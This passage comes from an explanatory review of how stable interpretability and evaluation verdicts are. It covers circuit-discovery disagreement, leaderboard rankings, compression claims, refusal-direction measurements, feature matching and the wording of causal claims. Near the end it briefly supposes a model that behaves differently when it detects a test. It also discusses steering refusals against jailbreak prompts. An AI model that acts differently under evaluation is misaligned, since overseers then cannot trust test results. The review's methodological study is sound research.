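The discarded analyses also affect how often two independent filings would agree. If two analysts each picked one of the 15,840 specifications at random, both would find a circuit about 23 percent of the time. They would both find one and make the same statement about it only 6 percent of the time.

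### Circuit size and the comparison with random circuits

The boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" explain little of the disagreement. When Mahale halved every boundary, the flip rate was 74.5 percent. Doubling them gave 72.3 percent, and dividing the circuits into equal thirds gave 70.2 percent. The rate was still 57.3 percent when the statement left out size altogether.

Circuit size causes more problems in the comparison with a null baseline. Mahale generated random circuits of the same sizes and applied the same rule to them. Their flip rate was 67.7 percent when pooled over all sizes, which makes circuit discovery look less consistent than chance. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the model's components, so all such circuits automatically get the same statement.

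| Connections in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones had a flip rate of 27.5 percent and the random ones 42.3 percent. Both averages understate the disagreement, because about 40 percent of the equal-size pairs have 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and at those sizes every circuit, even a random one, gets the same statement. Without those pairs, the rates are roughly 45 and 70 percent. So circuit discovery finds something that random selection doesn't, but two analysts with circuits of the same size would still often contradict each other.

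Under one pre-specified rule, the discovered and random circuits could be told apart. Mahale printed this verdict alongside the equal-size comparison. A reader who saw only the verdict and the pooled rates would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the one that comparison supports.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The grid also counts every specification equally, whereas real analysts share habits and default settings, so they may agree more often than specifications picked at random from the grid. Finally, the statements can take up to nine values, so they can disagree more often than pass-or-fail verdicts, which can differ in at most about half of all pairs.

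### Different circuits can carry out the same computation

Two analysts who find different circuits may both be right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that the field's own criteria did not guarantee a unique explanation in networks small enough to list every candidate. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

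*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents evidence of the same thing in language models. The researchers used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must answer D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They made three draws for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

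The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but circuits found with words from one frequency band generally worked on words from the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands' circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Moving the pruning threshold one step changed the circuits' size by a factor of two or three but changed how well they transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points.

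As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Their tests detected the difference. The minimum detectable effect in the main experiment was between 1.3 and 2.6 points of accuracy, so the tests could have missed a smaller specialisation.

Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. The pairs agreed on 60 percent of prompts, but unrelated circuits can also agree often. For example, two circuits that are each right 95 percent of the time will agree on 90.5 percent of prompts if their mistakes are independent. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions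 of one mechanism.

That conclusion is weakest for the small circuits, which make up a large part of the sample. The smallest were right about 51 percent of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Two circuits that can't do the task are hardly competing explanations of how the model does it. Mahale's method may partly explain the low accuracy, because it scored connections with fast gradient-based approximations. On the copying task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that one such method recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 percent. Requiring a circuit to perform the task before anyone describes it would probably remove some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's most accurate circuits.

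The two studies also test different claims. The claim that the model copies by finding the earlier occurrence can hold for all 75 circuits, but the claim that the mechanism is in the early layers depends on which circuit the analyst happened to find.

Even for a single circuit, the verdict can depend on which connections count as part of the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, not just those the method chose. In the copying experiments, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, enough to turn almost any fail into a pass.

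### Where the variation comes from

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), every stage of circuit discovery adds variation. Estimates of a component's importance vary a lot between inputs from the same distribution, and faster approximations vary more. The paper recommends repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting how stable the circuit is.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace the variation to causes that call for different responses. Some of it is measurement noise, which appears when an analyst draws new prompts of the same type. They reduce it by changing how the method scores a connection. The popular method EAP-IG moves the input from an altered prompt to the original in K small steps and records the gradient of the output with respect to an activation a at each step. It weights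 all the steps equally:

EAP-IG score = ((a_K − a_0) / K) × Σ gradient_k

Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step:

CEAP score = Σ gradient_k × (a_(k+1) − a_k)

Suppose the gradient is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second, and the activation moves from 0 to 1 during the first step and then stays at 1. The output changes by 4. CEAP gives a score of 4, and EAP-IG gives 2. In tests on four models, the circuits CEAP found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

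Rewording the prompts causes variation that better measurement can't remove, because the model uses different circuits for different wordings. For one grammar task in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no connections.

A verdict on a circuit can change with the prompts used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports experiments on variants of four tasks, which tested whether a circuit found on one variant explained the model's behaviour on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first item on a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 for that item and 0.27 for the eighth. With a threshold of 0.8, the circuit would correctly pass on prompts about the first item and correctly fail on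 prompts about the eighth.

Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can also vary widely between prompts simply because the full model's score changes very little on some of them. If the circuit's score changes by 0.76 and the full model's by 0.80, faithfulness is 0.95. If the changes are 0.05 and 0.01, faithfulness is 5, although the gap between circuit and model is still 0.04. Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation harmless, but a tool that applied a threshold to each prompt separately would report many meaningless failures.

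One proposed remedy, described in *The Parliament in the Model*, is a method called CIRCUS that runs circuit discovery under many settings and keeps only the connections found in more than half of them. This should help with measurement noise. But if different prompts use different circuits, a majority rule would drop connections that are essential for a minority of prompts. It might also leave very few connections in a case like Mahale's, where the median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections.

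### State-of-the-art claims

A common verdict in evaluations is that a new model is "state of the art", which usually means that it has the best average score on a set of tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested what else readers could safely assume about such a model. Oh compared every pair of models in the top 20 of ten public leaderboards as they stood in 2025 (the top 14 on two of them), and checked three things about the model with the better average in each pair.

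| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The lead is large | The average lead is more than 0.2 times its standard deviation across tasks |
| The lead is consistent | The model wins on more than 60 percent of tasks |
| The lead is robust | Reversing it requires removing more than 20 percent of tasks |

Suppose model A beats model B by 20 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of four others. A's average lead is 3.2 points, or 0.34 standard deviations, which passes the size threshold. But A wins only one of the five tasks, and removing that task reverses the ranking.

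At least one test failed for 52 percent of pairs across all ten leaderboards, with 39 percent on the language benchmark HELM MMLU and a high of 75 percent on a time-series leaderboard. The choice of metric also mattered, just as CPR and CMD can rank circuit-discovery methods differently. With the same time-series models and data, 62 percent of pairs failed when the leaderboard averaged absolute errors and 75 percent when it averaged squared errors, which give more weight to a few large errors.

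These tests have thresholds of their own, and Oh varied them. On HELM MMLU, the failure rate stayed above 30 percent whichever threshold Oh changed. Oh also writes that rates on all ten leaderboards remain above 50 percent under the most lenient settings. That can't be true of each leaderboard, because four were already below that level under the default settings.

A ranking can fail these tests and still be correct. The robustness test removes the leader's best tasks, which is much harsher than removing tasks at random, and a model can be better on average while losing on half the tasks. In all these cases the leader still has the best average on the full benchmark, but a reader who takes "state of the art" to mean "better at most things" will often be mistaken.

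### Claims that a compressed model is as good as the original

Developers often compress models by storing their weights with fewer bits, and often claim that the compressed model performs as well as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 such claims from papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. No source had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible or released question-by-question results for the tasks in its claim. Singh could not assess five of the claims, four because they lacked basic information, such as the sample size or the original model's score, and one because it used a graded score that the method couldn't handle.

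For the remaining 11, Singh calculated whether the test had enough questions to show that the two models were within 2 percentage points of each other. If the models differ in correctness on a share d of the questions, and the margin is m, the number of questions required is about

n = 6.18 × d / m²

This gives an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence when the models' true accuracies are equal. No developer had reported d, so Singh estimated it from similar published comparisons. Ten of the 11 tests were large enough, and remained so across the middle half of the estimates. The exception was the test in the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, where the verdict depends on the unmeasured value of d. That test used 1,838 questions. It needed 2,010 if d was 13.0 percent, but had enough if d was below 11.9 percent, as it was in 345 of the 792 comparisons behind the estimate.

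The number of claims that the audit found to have too few questions was less stable than its final table shows. It went from 1 of 12 to 5, then to 4, and finally to 1 of 11. Singh had registered a margin of 2 points in advance, but the rule also mentioned using a claim's own margin where it stated one, and that wording left room for choice. Singh first applied the 2 points to every claim, then interpreted the wording as allowing the differences that the developers had measured, and later withdrew that second interpretation.

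Singh also compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two tests. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model, and Singh repeated each of the eight comparisons with five random samples. The winner depended on the sample in five of the eight. Averaging over the five samples made the rankings more stable, and in six comparisons the ranking of the averages reversed in fewer than 5 percent of resamplings. Singh cautions, however, that five samples are too few to settle how stable the rankings are.

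Scoring choices can matter more than other changes in the analysis. In a side experiment, Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. With a pass mark of 50 percent, the same text would have failed under the first filter and passed under the second.

### One attempt or sixteen

A verdict can also depend on how many times a model has to succeed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

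The usual score is the share of single attempts that succeed. The stricter one is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 successes. If a model gets c of its six attempts at a question right, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. The score for the family is the product over its four questions. A single slip in six attempts at one question gives 5/15, so the family scores 33 percent even if every other answer was correct.

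The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on single attempts and averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure, which requires consistency. With a pass mark of 90 percent, 12 of the 18 models pass on single attempts, but only one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passes on the stricter measure.

| Model | Single attempts | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
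| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

When the measure changes, only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places in the ranking, including the two in the middle of this table. A ranked list would therefore have been more robust to the change than the pass/fail verdicts, since most of the passes become fails.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70 percent of the time. It does better because its failures are concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions a model gets wrong every time and half to inconsistency between attempts. Strict scoring also lowers human scores. Individual volunteers were right 91 percent of the time on the original questions, but all four were right on only 63 percent of them.

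The right measure depends on how the model is used. Success on single attempts matters to someone who checks each answer and can ask again, while someone who leaves a model to run unattended cares about consistency. "Passes at 90 percent" is ambiguous unless the author says which measure it refers to.

### When a verdict is stable enough to print

Mahale proposes a test that would work for evaluations as well as circuits. The analyst lists every defensible specification, with a source for each, and publishes the code that turns a result into a statement. The most common statement is fit to file if a large enough share of the specifications produce it (its modal share).

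For a pass-or-fail verdict, the modal share determines the flip rate. If a share p of the specifications give the more common verdict, two analysts who each pick a specification at random will disagree with a probability of about 2p(1 − p).

| Modal share | Chance that two analysts disagree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |

Under Mahale's loosest standard, 80 percent, a verdict would therefore be acceptable even if two analysts disagreed on it a third of the time, although in the same study a flip rate above 20 percent counts as unstable. A minimum of 95 percent seems more sensible for a verdict reported without any warning.

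A paper can justify printing such a verdict if at least 95 percent of the specifications in a list fixed in advance agree on it, counting analyses that produced no result as disagreeing. Agreement should reach that level for each metric separately, so that one metric can't dominate the total as comprehensiveness did. It should also be well above what random circuits or random answers would produce. None of the circuit studies above reports agreement that meets these conditions for a pass-or-fail verdict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes closest, since its conclusion held at neighbouring thresholds and, in a smaller experiment, on a second task. Even a verdict that meets these conditions can be wrong, because every specification can share the same invalid measurement.

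Whether a verdict is stable depends on the particular result and threshold, not on the tool that prints it. Model A in the earlier example scored 79 with one prompt and 82 with another, against a pass mark of 80, so its modal share is 50 percent. A model that scored between 90 and 94 with every reasonable prompt and seed would have a modal share of 100 percent. The same tool could print "pass" for that model and "depends on the prompt" for Model A.

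## Whether passing a threshold supports the claim

A model can pass a threshold reliably without supporting the claim based on that result. Suppose a model scores between 90 and 94 on an exam with every prompt and seed, and the pass mark of 80 was fixed months earlier. If the questions had leaked into its training data, the score would measure memory rather than skill. If the exam tested only algebra, the score could be a sound measure of algebra skill, but it would not show that the model is good at mathematics in general.

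The remedies differ. Researchers have to repair or replace a faulty measurement, whereas they can often fix an overclaim by rewording it.

### A score of 3.05 where the right answer was 1

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements that went wrong in a research programme on how language models decide to refuse requests. Each produced a plausible number instead of an error message.

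One analysis split a model's refusal signal into contributions from the model's components. Each attention head and MLP block in a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, and the refusal signal is the part of that total along a direction associated with refusing. As a check, the software divided the sum of the contributions by the actual signal, which should give 1. The check passed any result of at least 0.90, so it passed OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with a result of 3.05.

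OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the total, but the calculation had left out this step. The omission distorts both the total and the relative contributions. Suppose the attention and MLP blocks each add 2 units, but their outputs before rescaling are 8 and 4. The calculated total is then 12 instead of 4, and the MLP share is 33 percent instead of 50. In OLMo-3, the correction raised the MLP share from 23 to 38 percent.

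The parts added up to more than the whole, which was a sign of an error. Reblitz-Richardson multiplied each contribution by the model's own scaling factor, which brought the result to 0.9999, and changed the check to accept only results between 0.90 and 1.10. The uncorrected calculation gives about 1 on Llama and Qwen models, which don't rescale in this way, so a researcher who had tried it only on those would have seen no sign of the error. Even a two-sided limit can miss errors that cancel, such as when one contribution is too large and another too small.

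### A positive control that scored below the null baseline

Another measurement concerned whether refusal is related to how a model represents morality. Reblitz-Richardson found three directions associated with moral content and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the refusal direction lies in the space they span. Moral directions held out from that calculation served as the positive control, and random directions served as the null baseline.

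At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, the positive controls, which are directions known to be moral, scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score for refusal at this position therefore would not show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

The cause was that activations at this position vary in very few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

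PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here each λ is the variance along one independent direction. The ratio is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. At this token it was 14.7. A random direction in a D-dimensional space typically has about √(3/D) of its length in a three-dimensional subspace. That fraction is 0.03 when D is 4,000 but 0.45 when D is 14.7, so at this token almost any direction overlaps with the moral directions about as much as they overlap with one another.

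The fix is to drop the test wherever the positive control fails to beat the null baseline, and to use another position or measure instead. Changing the threshold would not help. Reblitz-Richardson also records the participation ratio as an early warning, but it can raise false alarms. In GPT-OSS-20B the ratio was low, but the test still worked, with the moral directions scoring 0.53 against a baseline of 0.48.

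### Two effects on either side of a detection limit

A different mistake involved the minimum detectable effect. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between pairs of similar requests, either completely or only in the moral subspace. With 11 pairs, only one of two effects exceeded its minimum detectable effect. Reblitz-Richardson treated this as a difference in kind, and the first headline was that refusal depends on something outside the moral subspace.

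A minimum detectable effect describes a study's sensitivity, and comparing two results to it reveals little about how they differ from each other. Suppose two effects are estimated at 0.030 and 0.025, each with a standard error of 0.010. The minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.028, so only the first effect exceeds it. But the difference between them is 0.005, with a 95 percent interval from −0.023 to 0.033, so the true effects may well be equal.

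Researchers can fix this by expressing each restricted effect as a share of the full effect and comparing the shares, with an interval for the difference. Repeating the experiment with 23 pairs gave these results.

| Outcome | Full swap | Moral subspace only | Share | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −0.083 | −0.028 | 34% | 0.024 |
| Moral judgement | 0.046 | 0.024 | 52% | 0.009 |

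Both restricted effects now exceeded their limits, and the conclusion became that the moral subspace carries less of the effect on refusal than of the effect on judgement. Even this was uncertain, because with 42 pairs the comparison of shares came to 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The conclusion changed again when a further experiment widened the moral subspace from 1 dimension to 16. The subspace's share of the effect on judgement rose from 5 to 66 percent, while its share of the effect on refusal levelled off at around a quarter.

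A fourth case shows how a saturated outcome can look like a discovery. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted incriminating reasoning into GPT-OSS-20B's train of thought, the model refused 7 of 7 harmless requests. With exculpatory reasoning inserted, it complied with 0 of 7 harmful ones. The asymmetry score was 1.0 with a zero-width interval, which suggested that reasoning can only push this model towards refusal. But the model had been refusing those harmful requests very firmly to begin with, and it complied with 6 of 10 when the inserted reasoning was stronger. The zero-width interval was the warning sign, as it was for the rounded results in *What Would Falsify It?*.

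All of this comes from one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models. The list also includes only the failures that somebody caught. One was in an earlier paper from the programme, which reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Correcting for the scale of the activations reduced this to about 2. Someone found the error by rereading the results after publication, not through the programme's checks. The cases show that a bad measurement can pass a threshold, but they are not enough to estimate how often that happens.

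### Features that match but don't transfer

To test whether two separately trained models have learned the same features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on each model and compare the features' decoder directions. A feature's decoder direction is the direction it contributes to the autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation. Under McCann's threshold, two features match if the cosine between their decoder directions is above 0.5. At least 98 percent of features in the later layers of the small bracket-reading models had a match. In Pythia-70m, a language model with public copies trained from nine random seeds, at least 99 percent of features in the middle layers had a match, and the average cosine was above 0.9.

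McCann then ran one model's autoencoder on another model's activations and measured explained variance, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. Explained variance was negative at every internal position in the bracket models and in most layers of Pythia. Rotating the second model's activations to line up with the first model's raised it to between 0.98 and 0.99 in the bracket models and between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia. Without that rotation, an autoencoder whose features "match" at 98 percent can do worse on the other model than always predicting the average.

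The rotation doesn't establish whether the features are the same. After the rotation, a Pythia feature's activity in one model had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 with its activity in the other. Reconstruction is also an easy test, since the bracket model's autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

The 98 percent is hard to explain. McCann found that the rotation between two Pythia models looks completely random, and a random rotation should scramble the decoder directions too. In Pythia's 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 4,096 random ones has a cosine of about 0.16, far below 0.9. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random values and their decoders moved little in training. Comparing untrained autoencoders would test this, but McCann gives no null baseline for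 the match.

Stricter criteria give much lower figures, even for two autoencoders trained on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) required a cosine similarity above 0.7 for the decoder directions and for the encoder directions, which determine when a feature activates. For the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of features met both conditions.

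Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matched features has similar effects on the output of image models. Li removed a feature and recorded the change in output, then did the same for its match in an autoencoder trained from another seed. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs passed. When the second autoencoder's decoder directions were random, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed.

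Close directions did not guarantee a pass. In one setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. Li gives a formula for how far apart two features' contributions are at the layer where they act:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures whether the features are active in the same places, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. When c = 0.95 and both ρ and r are 1, the error is 0.10. If ρ falls to 0.9, the error rises to 0.29, above the limit of 0.25, even though the directions haven't changed.

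The limit is Li's own choice, but Li also reports results for two others. Pass rates across settings range from 7.5 to 61 percent at a limit of 0.1, and from 16.3 to 75 percent at 0.5. A reader with a different standard can therefore see that the differences between settings remain.

Other common scores for autoencoders also need a null baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and fully trained ones scored 0.90, so both would pass a threshold of 0.85. For editing the model's behaviour, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar interpretability scores for autoencoders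 trained on a real language model and on one with random weights. By contrast, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), scores based on matching features to labelled concepts dropped sharply for untrained autoencoders, although another score, CKNNA, was higher for an untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

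Faithfulness has a similar problem, because researchers test a circuit while replacing the signals it receives from the rest of the model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether replacing these signals can make a worse circuit look better.

They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained models, including indirect object identification, and compared circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, where a smaller divergence means a more faithful circuit. They judged behaviour on 100 other prompts, mostly by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. A misranking is a pair of circuits in which the more faithful one scores worse on behaviour. In the table, "resampling" means that signals were replaced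 with ones from other prompts.

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked, resampling | Average loss in behaviour | Pairs misranked, signals set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% |

A coin toss would pick the worse circuit at most half the time, so faithfulness is informative under resampling but much less so when the replaced signals are set to zero. When faithfulness misranked a pair under resampling, the circuit it preferred was only slightly worse. Some of these misrankings are probably noise, since one point is a single prompt in a test set of 100. The differences were larger with zeros, where the preferred circuit in a misranked Edge-SP pair was 11.8 points worse on average.

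The two measures can also disagree legitimately. Suppose the full model gives the right name a probability of 51 percent and the wrong one 49 percent. A circuit that reverses these figures has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but gives a different answer. If the full model instead gives the right name 90 percent and a circuit gives it 60 percent, the divergence is 0.23 although the answer is the same. Someone who wants a circuit that reproduces the model's answers should compare the answers directly.

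To test whether the replaced signals cause misrankings, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of those, restoring about 5 percent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result shows that replaced signals can cause a misranking, but not how often they do.

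Requiring several metrics to agree is only a partial safeguard. Three versions of faithfulness all ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5 percent. Geng and colleagues also point out that "worse" refers only to behaviour, since a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Even a sound measurement supports only some claims. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this ladder to refusal.

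| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
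| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

Raising a threshold doesn't make a result support a stronger kind of claim. Suppose every harmful prompt in a test set is also rude. A probe could predict refusal with 99 percent accuracy by detecting rudeness. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent would not reveal this, but changing the probed activations and checking whether refusals change would.

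Intervention experiments can also mislead when components are redundant. Suppose activating either of two attention heads makes a model refuse, but switching off one has no effect because the other takes over. Each head is then sufficient for refusal, but neither is necessary. A researcher who finds only one of them can say that it triggers refusal, but would be wrong to call it "the refusal mechanism". The circuit for indirect object identification has backup heads of this kind.

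An intervention can also change a model's behavior for reasons unrelated to the intervention's label. Reblitz-Richardson had reported that pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a "harmfulness" direction reversed 23 percent of its decisions to comply or refuse. A later test added random directions of the same length as a baseline. The 95th percentile for random directions was 61 percent of replies reversed at one strength and 83 percent at another, while the harmfulness direction reversed none at either. The original 23 percent was therefore not evidence that harmfulness in particular drives refusal.

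Counterfactuals are in one way easier to study in a model than in a patient, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But it is hard to know what the change represents, since an edit meant to alter refusal may also alter politeness or topic. Joshi and colleagues stress that a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed.

They add that evidence on the right rung may still fit several explanations. An autoencoder could rebuild the activations equally well using one feature for speech and another for music, or using two different mixtures of speech and music. Good reconstruction alone therefore can't show which description the model itself uses. The training penalty on active features narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

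### How often the wording goes further than the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. They assigned a rung to each claim's method and a rung to its wording. Probing is on the first rung and activation patching is on the second. Wording such as "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" is on the third. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

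One claim had no method to classify. Of the other 185, 99 had a gap (53.5 percent, interval about 44 to 63), and 23 of those gaps spanned two rungs. When the researchers stopped counting gaps that came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47.0 percent. Gaps were about as common in the body of a paper as in its abstract, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

These figures depend heavily on the annotator. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the work from a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 percent for DeepSeek V3 to 66 percent for Mistral Large, and Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42 percent this time. All seven agreed on whether there was a gap for only 48 percent of claims. Their agreement on the rung of each claim's wording was 0.56 after correcting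 for chance, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The coding rules also make gaps more likely. A claim that a layer "may encode" a concept is put on the same rung as a claim that it does. The most debatable word is "encodes", which many researchers use to mean only that a probe can find the information. The pilot's codebook puts it on the third rung, but the checklist for authors in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, and one of their own examples of inflated wording comes from a paper whose results several groups have replicated.

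Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten well-known papers for identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate another, normally dormant pathway.

| Question | Result |
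|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on identification assumptions? | None does; six discuss some assumptions and four state none |
| Does it use a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of those assumptions? | Five do, three do in part and two do not |
| Does it test whether the claim could be false? | None does fully; three do in part |

The two papers that separated validation from assumptions were both about how such methods fail. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the problem is.

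The audit also seems too harsh in places. It gives Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect object identification no credit for a test that could have proved its claim false. But the paper's completeness test could have done so, and it did reveal a gap in the circuit, though the paper didn't call what it was testing an assumption.

An extension to 30 papers found that 19 or 26 used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements between two coders. It also reports that none of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had such a section.

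Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, and name the strategy that supports it. Authors should then list the assumptions in the paper, say what evidence would count against each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Much of this would fit in the "permitted conclusion" line of a full report. For a circuit that passes at a faithfulness of 0.9, that line could read: "This circuit reproduces most of the behaviour on these prompts. We did not test whether other circuits do too."

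### Useful without a unique explanation

Many researchers would reply that a method can be useful even if it doesn't give a unique explanation of what the model does. For example, concepts extracted from a chess program have improved the play of grandmasters, and steering can make a model refuse requests. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should judge their progress by success on well-chosen practical tasks.

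Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. They cite probes that failed on new kinds of data and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question. A practical test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use.

This objection is a good one against broad claims but not narrow ones. If a company wants a probe to flag harmful requests, testing it on a fresh sample of the company's own traffic gives better evidence that it works than a theory of how the model represents harm. An explanation matters more when no test can cover the relevant cases, such as jailbreaks not yet invented or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Lin and Liu likewise exempt papers that describe what a method achieves and make no causal claim.

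Suppose a developer sets a threshold in advance, that a model steered along a refusal direction must refuse 90 percent of jailbreak prompts. Steering raises refusals from 60 to 94 percent on 500 jailbreak prompts that were not used to find the direction, and from 2 to 3 percent on harmless requests. Random directions of the same length give 61 percent on the jailbreak prompts. The developer may claim that steering along this direction makes the model refuse far more jailbreaks of the tested kinds and slightly more harmless requests, and that random directions do not have the same effect. To claim that it works on new kinds of jailbreak, the developer would have to test it on kinds that were not used to find the direction. The developer would also have to show that the model uses the direction without steering, and that no other pathway produces refusals, before calling it "the refusal mechanism".

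## What readers conclude from verdicts and from tables

Even when a developer words a claim exactly as the evidence allows, readers may take it to mean more. Complete tables and full entries both depend on readers weighing the evidence sensibly. Since 1963, psychologists and statisticians have studied how well people do this, mostly with p-values. A recent study tested language models that read the output of software tools.

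### The same difference with two p-values

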